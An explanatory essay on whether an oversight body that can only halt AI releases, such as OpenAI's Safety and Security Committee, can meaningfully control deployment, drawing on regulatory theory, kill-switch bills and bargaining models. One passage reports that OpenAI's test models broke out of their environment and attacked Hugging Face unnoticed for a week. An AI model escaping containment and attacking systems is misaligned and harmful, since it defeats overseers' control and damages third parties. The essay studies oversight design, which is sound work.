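# Can an oversight body with only a halt power control AI deployment?

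## What a halt-only oversight body is and which AI bodies resemble one

Companies that build large AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, but a few bodies can overrule them. Some are committees of a company's own board, and others are government agencies. For several of these bodies, the strongest power is to order the company to withhold a model or take it offline.

A halt power is the legal or contractual authority to order that an activity stop or not start. A halt-only oversight body has no other binding power. It cannot fine a developer, attach conditions to a release or rewrite the developer's plan. It can advise and criticise, but the developer is free to ignore it. The nearest example in AI, a committee of OpenAI's board, departs from this definition in several ways, so the definition describes an extreme case to compare real bodies against.

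### Block, suspension and recall

A hypothetical developer finishes training a model, Heron, in January and plans to release it in April. In March the company's testers find that Heron can locate security holes in hospital software faster than specialists can. An overseer who then forbids the release is imposing a pre-release block, a halt that comes before the developer offers the model to users. The company loses expected revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Few people outside the company notice, because nobody has built anything on Heron yet.

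Suppose the overseer lets the release go ahead. By June twenty million people use Heron, and criminals have used it to break into three hospitals. The overseer orders the developer to switch the model off while engineers find out what went wrong. This is a suspension, a temporary halt of something already running. The overseer could have left the restart conditions vague in April, but now they matter, because they set out what the developer must show before Heron may run again. If nobody states them, a ten-day suspension can last for months. If they are too easy, the model comes back with the same fault.

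Now suppose there was no suspension either, and a year passes. Hospitals use Heron to plan their operating theatres, and several thousand firms sell products that run on it. Researchers then show that nobody can repair the fault, and the overseer orders the developer to withdraw the model for good. This is a recall, an order to withdraw a model that users already have or depend on, and it immediately causes harm of its own. It may also be incomplete. If the developer has published Heron's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves, copies on other people's machines will keep working after the developer removes the model from its servers.

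A halt therefore disrupts more people as the model spreads, while the evidence for halting improves. At first the overseer has only test results. After a year it can point to people the model has harmed, but by then many others need the model. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is especially acute for an overseer that can only halt, because it has no milder measure to use while the evidence is still coming in.

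What triggers a halt and who has to act matter as much as its timing. The trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires the halt. A rule can fix the trigger in advance ("any model that breaks into a test network") or leave it to the overseer's judgment. A slow or distracted overseer lets a model through if the developer may release it unless the overseer objects, but holds it back if the developer must wait for approval.

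### What meaningful control would require

An overseer can hold a halt power and still control very little. It controls deployment in a useful sense only if developers behave differently before release. For example, a developer who expects a block in April has a reason to spend February training the hospital-hacking ability out of Heron or building filters around it. That works only if the threat of a halt is credible and the developer can tell what the overseer objects to. A block that moves the release of an unchanged Heron from April to June only delays deployment.

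The halt also has to come in time, which depends on what the overseer knows and when. In the summer of 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. An overseer who relies on the developer for information cannot learn of an incident before the developer does. A pre-release block would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

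The control also has to last for years, through changes of staff, ownership and government. An overseer that never uses its power can become afraid to use it. It can also be captured, so that its decisions serve the companies it oversees, or a political patron, instead of its mandate. Whether control lasts also depends on its legal form. With OpenAI reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that its safety committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

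In practice, a body can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A well-informed committee might stop one dangerous model but have no effect on how the company trains later ones.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices across both organisations.

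OpenAI's safety committee started with no halt power. When the board formed it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and one of its four leading members was the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards, and in September the board adopted its proposals, which are set out in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

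The following year OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit arm to raise capital more easily, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general has a say because state law makes that office the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general attached terms in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), these terms let the committee require "mitigation measures", "up to and including halting the release" of a model. It can do so even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release, so the decision rests on the committee's own judgment.

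The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but may attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The larger change was outside backing for those powers. Before October 2025, the committee's authority rested on decisions of OpenAI's own board. OpenAI has now made commitments to two state attorneys general, who could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

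The extent of the committee's authority is less clear. The agreements keep its powers "consistent with current practice", and Not For Private Gain traced the description of that practice to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published. The wording plainly covers blocking a model before release, but it is less clear whether it covers suspension or recall. "Halting the release" might cover a model already in public use, and "mitigation measures" might include taking one offline, but the clause does not expressly mention withdrawing a model from its users.

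In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain quotes his later testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying a model, and that he recalled no pushback.

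Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most oversight bodies inside AI companies have produced, but it is still thin. It shows that the committee acts and that OpenAI has so far gone along. He did not say which models were late, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them in the meantime, so we can't tell whether the committee influences more than release dates. Kolter used the word "requested", and the committee has apparently never had to deal with a refusal from OpenAI. The informal delays arose because the company waits for the committee's review, so a question from the committee can hold up a launch without anyone ordering a halt.

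Still, the committee has more than a halt power. It can also set conditions for a release, and Kolter told O'Brien that it can ask for a delay "until certain mitigations are met". The September 2024 reforms also gave it the power to approve the framework that defines the requirements for a successful model launch, along with regular reports on how models behave after release. Its members sit on the Foundation's board, which appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them. If those directors defied the committee, it could take the matter to the rest of the board. The committee has no power to fine.

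The power to halt differs only slightly from the power to set conditions. If an overseer blocks Heron and says it would decide differently if the hospital-hacking ability were gone, it has in effect set a condition. The two powers differ when the developer offers a different fix. A body with power over conditions can insist on the fix it asked for, while a halt-only body can only keep blocking until it sees a version it will accept.

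Kolter still chairs the committee. Its newest member, since September 2026, is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Inside Philanthropy lists two other members, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency. Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, was the fourth member in 2024, and OpenAI's page about its structure lists her as a Foundation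 director. If she remains on the committee, it has five members. All the members are part-time, and critics doubt that the committee has the staff or independence its task requires.

### What governments can order

On paper, the United States has almost the reverse of a halt-only body. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement and gave officials no power to stop a model. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, treats the result as de facto licensing. A government's power to halt AI may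 therefore come from a statute written for another purpose, with no triggers or restart conditions designed for AI models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has much broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate such a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider to take increasingly strict measures, from complying with its legal duties, to reducing a serious risk found in an evaluation, to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

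The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a requested measure, including a halt. It can also fine providers for faults that would not justify withdrawing a model from its users.

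The Act, however, lets a provider release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval, so if the Commission objects, it must act after the launch. OpenAI's committee has far fewer powers, but it has the advantage that the company waits for its review before releasing a model.

### Four older institutions for comparison

Halts of AI systems are few and recent. Other fields have decades of experience with them, and four are close enough to be useful.

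The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one under way. The agency also inspects trial sites and decides whether the drug may go on sale.

In medical research, the ethics board of a US hospital or university can suspend a study, and a federal office can suspend the institution's authorisation to run federally funded research on people. The board can also require changes before it approves a study, and the office can attach conditions to an authorisation instead of suspending it.

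The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the operator of a power reactor to shut it down. It also licenses reactors, keeps inspectors on site and fines operators.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading when prices fall by a set amount. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index triggers a fifteen-minute pause. The exchanges and their federal regulator can also investigate and fine traders.

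All four halts therefore belong to institutions with other powers, so they test the halt power but not a halt-only body. If drug companies comply promptly with clinical holds, it may be partly because the FDA will later decide whether they can sell the drug. An AI oversight body without that second power could not count on the same compliance. Failures carry over more readily, because if a regulator with licences, inspectors and fines still did not stop a dangerous activity, there is little reason to expect a body with only a halt power to do better. Rare use is the hardest result to interpret, since a regulator may rarely use its halt simply because its milder tools work.

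## The case that the power to halt is enough

An overseer that can halt a launch may rarely have to, because a developer that fears a halt will fix its model beforehand. The overseer then gets the change it wanted without ordering it. If so, the number of halts is a poor measure of the power, because most of its effect is in cases where no halt occurs.

The fullest version of this argument comes from American administrative law rather than AI. In *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (2012), Brigham Daniels studied powers so drastic that agencies hardly ever use them, such as the Federal Communications Commission's power to take away a broadcaster's licence and the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) power to end a charity's tax exemption. Daniels called a power a "regulatory nuke" if it can ruin its target or disrupt a large part of society, and is too politically damaging to use in all but extreme cases.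 Recalling an AI model that hospitals depend on would fit both parts of this definition. Blocking a model before release fits less well because it hurts few people besides the developer, so an overseer should find it easier to do.

Daniels took his theory from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Schelling wanted to know how a country could win concessions with weapons it hoped never to fire. Daniels thinks agencies similarly get most of the value of a drastic power by threatening to use it.

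### Threat, response, launch, retaliation

Daniels sets this out as a game between an agency and its target, in which each looks ahead to what the other will do.

The overseer moves first and decides whether to make a threat. In the hypothetical case of Heron, it might warn the developer in February that it will block the April release unless the developer removes Heron's ability to hack hospitals. The developer then complies or refuses. If it complies, the game ends, because the overseer has no reason to punish it. If it refuses, the overseer must block the release or back down. If the overseer blocks Heron, the developer can retaliate, for instance by going to court or lobbying politicians to cut the overseer's powers.

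The agency can also stay silent. The target then decides whether to break the rules, and if it does, the agency decides whether to act. Many targets comply without being threatened, because they know the power exists.

Compliance is the best result for the agency, since it gets what it wanted and gives up almost nothing. Carrying out the threat harms both sides. Daniels thinks backing down is worse for the agency than never having made the threat, because everyone watching learns that it will not follow through.

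His opening example is Yale Law School, which barred military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress had given the Department of Defense the power to cut off a whole university's federal funding if any part of it kept recruiters out. Yale received about $300 million a year, most of it outside the law school. The department issued an ultimatum, the law school fought it in court and lost, and in 2007 it let the recruiters in. The threat worked without being carried out, so a count of universities that lost their funding would not include Yale.

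### When a developer would comply

A developer's decision can be put as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that the overseer will halt the model if the developer refuses to change it. Let *L* be what the halt would cost the developer and *C* the cost of complying. A developer that cares only about money complies if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

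Suppose a halt would cost $500 million and removing Heron's hacking ability would cost $50 million. The developer complies if it puts the chance of a halt above 10%. At 8% the expected loss is $40 million, so it's cheaper to take the risk. At 20% the expected loss is $100 million, twice the cost of the fix.

The best argument for a halt power is that the overseer does not have to convince the developer that it will certainly act. The more valuable the launch, the less likely a halt has to seem. If a halt would cost the developer $2 billion, a 2.5% chance of one is enough to justify a repair that costs less than $50 million. The overseer also does not need to know how to repair the model, because the developer's engineers will look for the cheapest repair that satisfies the overseer.

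By the same arithmetic, the threat is weaker if everyone expects a halt to last only a few weeks. Such a halt might cost $100 million instead of $500 million, and the developer would then comply only if it thought a halt more likely than not. Vermont Law School and William Mitchell College of Law faced the same threat as Yale, but they had little federal money to lose and no medical school to protect. They kept the recruiters out and lost the funds. Compliance also has drawbacks beyond the work it takes. Daniels points out that a target that deals with an agency repeatedly has to worry about the precedent it sets by giving in.

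The developer must also believe that complying will make a halt less likely. If it expects a 5% chance of a halt even after fixing Heron, the fix is worth $50 million only if refusing would raise that chance above 15%. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that threats in general work only if the target is assured that it will be safe if it complies. If an overseer raises new objections after each repair, the developer has less reason to make the next one.

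### The wetlands veto

Daniels's most striking figures are about wetlands. Anyone who wants to dredge or fill a wetland in the United States generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto that permit. The veto is much like a pre-release block because an outside body can stop a project that the main decision-maker would allow.

The EPA vetoed 13 permits between 1972 and 2010. The Corps processed more than 1.3 million applications between 1988 and 2010. Even if all 13 vetoes had come in those later years, the EPA would have vetoed at most one application in 100,000.

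As a law student, Daniels concluded that he would almost certainly never come across this veto. A few months into practice, he worked on a case, not among the 13, in which the EPA threatened to use it. The two sides settled, and Daniels says the threat drove the whole settlement.

We don't know how many other cases went the same way. Daniels concedes that it is often hard to learn how often an agency makes such threats, and for wetlands he offers one case from his own experience. Vetoes would be very rare if applicants feared the EPA, but also if they had stopped thinking about it. He suggests looking at how many targets obey the underlying rule. If most do, a rarely used power may be working well, and if violations are common, it is ineffective. That is a sensible test, though people may obey for other reasons. Wetland developers, for example, also deal with the Corps, which can refuse a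 permit or attach conditions to it without the EPA.

### Ways to make a threat believable

A drastic threat easily sounds like a bluff, because carrying it out would hurt the agency too. Daniels draws six remedies from Schelling's work.

Congress can take away an agency's choice about whether to act. One way is to set a tripwire, a clear line that brings punishment to whoever crosses it. US tax law flatly forbids charities to endorse candidates, and Daniels thinks this makes a better tripwire than the vaguer rule against devoting a "substantial part" of their activities to lobbying. A statute can also give the decision to someone more eager to act. Many environmental laws let citizens sue an agency that neglects a duty, so the agency can't quietly drop the matter.

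An agency that keeps discretion over whether to carry out a threat can benefit from uncertainty about what it will do. A target may doubt that the agency would choose to follow through but still fear that events could push it to do so, which is the idea behind brinkmanship. The agency can also make its threat more credible by announcing it publicly, which puts its reputation at stake, or by pointing to similar cases in which a concession now would weaken its position. Or it can take a smaller step first to show that it is willing to take the larger one.

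Daniels also describes a case in which one of these remedies, a lawsuit, made an agency's idle threat real, but the retaliation that followed still defeated it. In 1972 the EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus, rejected a clean-air plan for Los Angeles because it would miss a legal deadline. The region had six months to produce a better one, or the EPA would write its own. Neither the region nor the EPA acted in that time, so several cities and residents sued, and a federal court ordered the EPA to act. The agency's plan included petrol rationing that could have cut the area's consumption by 82% by 1977, but a public outcry and intervention by Congress ended it.

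### Why advice without a veto fails

Daniels wrote about agencies that already had drastic powers. Most AI committees and review boards can only advise, and some writers see this as the main fault in AI governance.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the military use of AI research. Universities and companies produce ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody who writes or reads them has the authority to stop a project. Responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame another. An institution that turns down military money loses out to a competitor that accepts it. The review can then become a substitute for changing the decision, since everyone can say they considered the risks.

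Their remedy is a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over research or publication as such. The triggers would be set in advance, and researchers could appeal. In one sample charter, a committee of eight has 30 days to decide, and a veto needs five votes.

The paper includes a small mathematical model. It assumes that a decision passes through *n* people or offices, each with a probability α of coordinating with the next. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

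ρ = α^(*n*−1) / *n*.

With the paper's default values, α = 0.95 and *n* = 6, ρ is about 13%. Competition also keeps voluntary restraint low, at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two numbers by the thoroughness of the ethics review to get the share of harm prevented, so even a complete review prevents only about 2% of the harm. A veto raises ρ to 1 and sets restraint at whatever level the veto body enforces. If that level is 0.8, a complete review prevents 80% of the harm.

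That gap follows directly from the model's assumptions that nobody defies or evades a veto and that the veto body never hesitates. The model illustrates how advice could fail, but it assumes the obedience that Daniels's game is meant to explain.

The paper's three precedents are nuclear non-proliferation, ethics boards in medical research and export controls. Each is backed by further penalties. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, a university without a working ethics board can lose its federal research funding, and an exporter risks fines and up to 20 years in prison. These cases support giving an oversight body binding power rather than an advisory role, but none relies on a halt power alone. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that violations need material and automatic consequences.

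OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to delay a release in September 2024, a change that supporters of a halt power recommend. OpenAI agreed to the committee's two formal requests for a delay, but it might have done so even if the committee could only advise, so we can't tell from those requests how much the new power added.

### Kill switches for emergencies

Supporters of a government "kill switch" argue that somebody has to be able to turn off an AI system in an emergency. If a system is attacking a power grid, a fine or a negotiation over safeguards will come too late.

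The British Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose such a power as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. "The gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable," he said. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven other MPs as sponsors, including two Conservatives.

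The clause would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. To use these powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of important computer systems, and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The government would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, and the High Court could award compensation or cancel the measures officials took to enforce the rules.

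Much of the clause is about making a shutdown possible in practice. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The restart conditions include reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. In Daniels's terms, preparing for a shutdown makes the threat of one more believable, because a minister whose officials have rehearsed a shutdown is more likely to order one.

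The power would still give the government little influence over ordinary releases. It applies only once something has gone badly wrong, so it could not have kept Heron off the market in April. It might have applied in June, after criminals used Heron to break into three hospitals, but only if the damage threatened to become catastrophic. A developer deciding in February whether to spend $50 million on a fix would give such a remote possibility little weight.

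The Commons debated the amendment with many others on 16 June 2026, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. It was not among the three amendments that MPs voted on that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

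Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revision also covers companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale, so it better fits a model that British users reach through a data centre abroad. Anyone who failed to make the required preparations could go to prison for up to two years, so its backers evidently did not want to rely on the shutdown order alone.

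The Lords committee had probably dealt with this version by early September, since UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) begins at clause 37 and the new clause would follow clause 29. A Grand Committee does not hold votes, so the sponsor of a contested amendment normally withdraws it and may try again at a later stage.

Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Neither that bill nor the British proposal gives a government a power it can threaten to use until it becomes law, and in Britain ministers would then have to write the regulations.

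A legal power also needs technical means behind it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what governments would need. The institute favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The measures include tracking where advanced AI chips are and concentrating them in data centres that inspectors can monitor. Governments would have to build much of this before an emergency. The paper is about a halt that several governments coordinate, which is far more demanding than ordering one company to hold back one model. But even an order to switch off one model can't be fully enforced if nobody can find all the computers running it.

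### Would a developer believe the threat?

All of these arguments depend on the target's belief that the overseer will act. The 10% threshold in the Heron example is harder to reach than it sounds, because before a halt does the developer any harm, the overseer must notice the problem, decide to order a halt, and keep the order in force despite lawsuits and political pressure.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of the first at 60%, the second at 40% and the third at 50%. The chance of all three is then 12%, and the expected loss from a $500 million halt is $60 million, so the developer pays for the $50 million fix. If it comes to think that the overseer would order a halt in only 25% of such cases, rather than 40%, the combined chance falls to 7.5% and the expected loss to $37.5 million. The developer then skips the fix, even though a halt would still cost $500 million.

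Real developers will not calculate so neatly. Daniels notes that people judge rare disasters badly, taking some far too seriously and ignoring others. A nervous company might give way at a 3% risk, while a confident one might ignore a risk of 20%.

OpenAI's committee can use some of the methods Daniels describes. The two state attorneys general behind it might act if the committee did not, much like the citizens who sued the EPA. The committee also reviews one model after another, so giving way on one would weaken its position on the next. But because its proceedings are confidential, it can't easily stake its reputation on a public threat.

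Daniels's own examples include targets that defied an agency's threat. In 2008, 33 American churches began an annual protest in which pastors defied the tax rules by preaching about election candidates. Churches sent their sermons to the IRS and dared it to respond. By the time Daniels wrote, the IRS had not pursued them. He attributes the agency's weakness largely to having no useful step between doing nothing and revoking a church's tax exemption. An agency with a drastic power and "very little else", he writes, is at a real disadvantage in getting targets to comply. OpenAI's committee has an intermediate step, since it can require a particular safeguard. A halt-only body can only ask for one, and if the developer refuses, the body must either order a halt or let the matter drop.

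## The case that the power to halt is too blunt on its own

American regulators were complaining about this choice in the early 1970s, when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, looked at how agencies used fines. According to ACUS's *Civil Money Penalties as a Sanction* (1972), officials who had no power to fine were frustrated at having to make harsh "all-or-nothing decisions", such as whether to revoke a licence. Revoking a licence could ruin a company over a minor offence and hurt people who had nothing to do with it, but leaving the licence alone meant the company got away with the offence.

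ACUS advised agencies to seek the power to fine in addition to the stronger powers they already had. Fines would help where suspending or revoking a licence was too harsh for the offence, or where an agency could not realistically use its strongest power because the public depended on the offender's services. The second case would apply to the hypothetical Heron once hospitals relied on it.

Fines had problems too. In the 1971 fiscal year, twenty federal departments and agencies collected more than $10 million from over 15,000 cases, an average of less than $1,000 per case. Under most of the laws that authorized fines, an agency had to prove its case afresh in a federal court before it could collect. Agencies settled more than 90% of their cases, and some officials warned that the worst offenders escaped by refusing to settle. ACUS therefore wanted Congress to let agencies impose some fines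 themselves. Congress followed the advice "in hundreds of contexts" over the next two decades, according to ACUS's *Use of APA Formal Procedures In Civil Money Penalty Proceedings*.

Officials tend to want more powers, so their complaints are weak evidence on their own. Congress evidently found the complaints convincing, but that doesn't show whether companies behaved better afterwards.

### The enforcement pyramid

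The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite built a theory of regulation around the same problem. He thinks regulators need a range of penalties, from warnings to closure, that they apply in rising order of severity. He drew these graduated sanctions as a pyramid, which he developed further with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a typical enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes. If the company still refuses to comply, the regulator closes the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because the regulator settles most cases there.

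The regulator starts gently because companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite thinks that most of them obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and that a regulator that treats them as crooks will lose their goodwill. Others obey only when it is profitable, and they will exploit a regulator that never punishes. A regulator often can't tell in advance which kind of company it is dealing with, but it can find out by cooperating first, punishing the company if it cheats, and forgiving it once it reforms.

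With such a pyramid, Heron's overseer might write to the developer in February, formally warn it two weeks later and fine it $20 million in March. By April the developer has seen the overseer carry out two threats, so it has good reason to believe the third, to halt deployment. A halt-only body has no steps between the letter and the halt. Until it acts, the developer has no evidence that it will carry out its threat, and can spend those weeks haggling without penalty.

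Braithwaite argues that a company has less to gain from defiance when the regulator has many penalties than when it has one. He thinks this is "especially true where the single deterrence option is cataclysmic". A regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air can use it only against the most extraordinary offences, so the station doesn't take the threat seriously.

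But he doesn't want regulators to give up the drastic power. If a regulator has only mild penalties, a determined company can absorb them all, and persuasion becomes less effective. In his theory, the harsher the final penalty, the more cases end at the bottom of the pyramid. The pyramid is therefore an argument for giving a halt-only body more powers, with the halt at the top.

There is less evidence for this than the theory's fame suggests. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, and found a group with enormous powers that he called "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. The core agencies in the group never or hardly ever used these powers, and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. A lawyer for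 a consumer group described the Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

Supporters of a halt power could cite the same finding, because these agencies appear to have relied on threats, much as Daniels would expect. But Braithwaite concedes that his data can't show how effective the 96 agencies were. An agency that rarely punishes companies may have scared them into obeying, or it may have become too friendly with them.

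Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation*, which shares the book's title, cites later research as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of studies on deterring corporate crime. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* challenges the idea that a harsher final penalty always helps. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and treats this as a refutation of the "benign big gun" as a general theory of social action. Armed revolt is very different from closing a factory or blocking a model, though, so the finding has little direct bearing on company regulation.

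### What a body that can only refuse has to accept

A mathematical model from research on local public spending, including school budgets, can also show the weakness of a halt-only body. In Oregon in the 1970s, a school board that wanted to spend more than an amount fixed by law had to ask local voters. Voters could accept or reject the budget but couldn't propose a different one. If they rejected it, spending fell back to the legal amount, which was zero in many districts.

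A voter might want the schools to spend $50 million and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the budget would leave the schools with $40 million, she would accept anything up to $60 million. If it would leave them with $20 million, she would accept up to $80 million, and if it would leave them with nothing, up to $100 million, twice what she wants. A school board that wants the largest possible budget will ask for the most she would accept.

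In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) proved a general version of this result for an electorate with many voters. They wrote, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat", meaning the proposer's threat over the voters. One odd consequence is that most voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then hurts them less. Another is that the worse an old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement a highway department can get voters to approve, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

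A halt-only body is in the voters' position. The developer decides what model to offer, and the body can only accept or refuse it. Let *s* be the model's level of safety. Suppose releasing the model is worth *s* − 6 to the body, and a halt is worth 0. The body will then accept any model with

*s* − 6 ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ 6.

Suppose a developer would choose a safety level of 2 if nobody were watching, and could go as high as 10 and still make a profit. If safety costs the developer money and it knows the oversight body will settle for 6, it will offer only 6. The halt power has then raised safety from 2 to 6, a considerable gain, but the body would prefer 10 and has no way to get there.

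The calculation changes once people depend on the model. Suppose a recall would now cost the body 3, because hospitals would have to cancel operations and ministers would blame the body. A recall is then worth −3, so the body will tolerate any model with

*s* − 6 ≥ −3, or *s* ≥ 3.

If a halt leaves the body worse off by *c*, the developer only has to offer 6 − *c*. When *c* reaches 4, the developer only has to offer 2, the level it would have chosen anyway, so the halt power has no effect. Any retaliation the body fears from the developer, such as lobbying to cut the body's budget, also adds to *c*.

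A developer can take advantage of the difference between the threshold for blocking a launch and the threshold for recalling a deployed model. It launches Heron in April with a safety level of 6, and over the following year it loosens the filters that irritate paying customers until the level falls to 3. The body would have blocked Heron at level 3 in April, but a year later it would gain nothing by recalling it.

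Harms smaller than the cost of a halt also go uncontrolled. Suppose a fault in Heron will cost hospitals $40 million before the next version replaces it, and repairing it would cost the developer $10 million. Suspending Heron during the repair would cost the hospitals $100 million. A sensible halt-only body would leave Heron running, and a developer that expects this has no financial reason to make the repair. A body that could fine the developer $20 million would get the repair made without cancelling any operations.

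Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote in which the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. Real developers know less, which helps the overseer. Suppose release is worth 12 − *s* to the developer, which knows only that the body's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8. If a refusal is final, an offer of 6 has an even chance of being accepted and is worth 3 on average, while an offer of 8 is certain to be accepted and is worth 4. The developer therefore offers 8, two points more than it would if it knew the minimum was 6.

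But a refusal is rarely final. A developer that can come back a month later may start with a low offer and raise it until the body agrees, especially if the delay does it little harm.

Because an overseer reviews one model after another, it could also turn down a 6 today to get better offers in future. It could even announce that it will refuse anything below 10, and if the developer believed this, the halt power would work as well as a power to set conditions. But the body would have to be willing to block a model that it would be content to release if it considered that model alone. The problem of the credible threat therefore arises again, even when the body loses nothing by halting.

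### College football's "death penalty"

American college sport provides a well-known example of a halt too drastic to repeat. In June 1985, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which makes and enforces the rules, adopted a penalty for repeat offenders. If a university committed a major violation less than five years after being penalized for an earlier one, the NCAA could shut down its team in that sport for up to two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). People soon called this the "death penalty". The Dallas Morning News' *How the death penalty derailed SMU football into a decades long journey* (2024) reports that at first nobody believed the NCAA would use it.

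Southern Methodist University (SMU) was the first repeat offender to come before the NCAA's infractions committee under the new rule. It was already serving a two-year ban from the end-of-season bowl games and had lost 45 football scholarships. As Daniels describes, it still paid players a total of $61,000 during 1985 and 1986, then lied about it. In February 1987 the committee cancelled SMU's 1987 football season and cut the next one from eleven games to seven, all away from home. Even the NCAA's enforcement director, David Berst, had joined SMU in asking for more limited sanctions, according to Sports Illustrated's *Shame on You, SMU* (1987).

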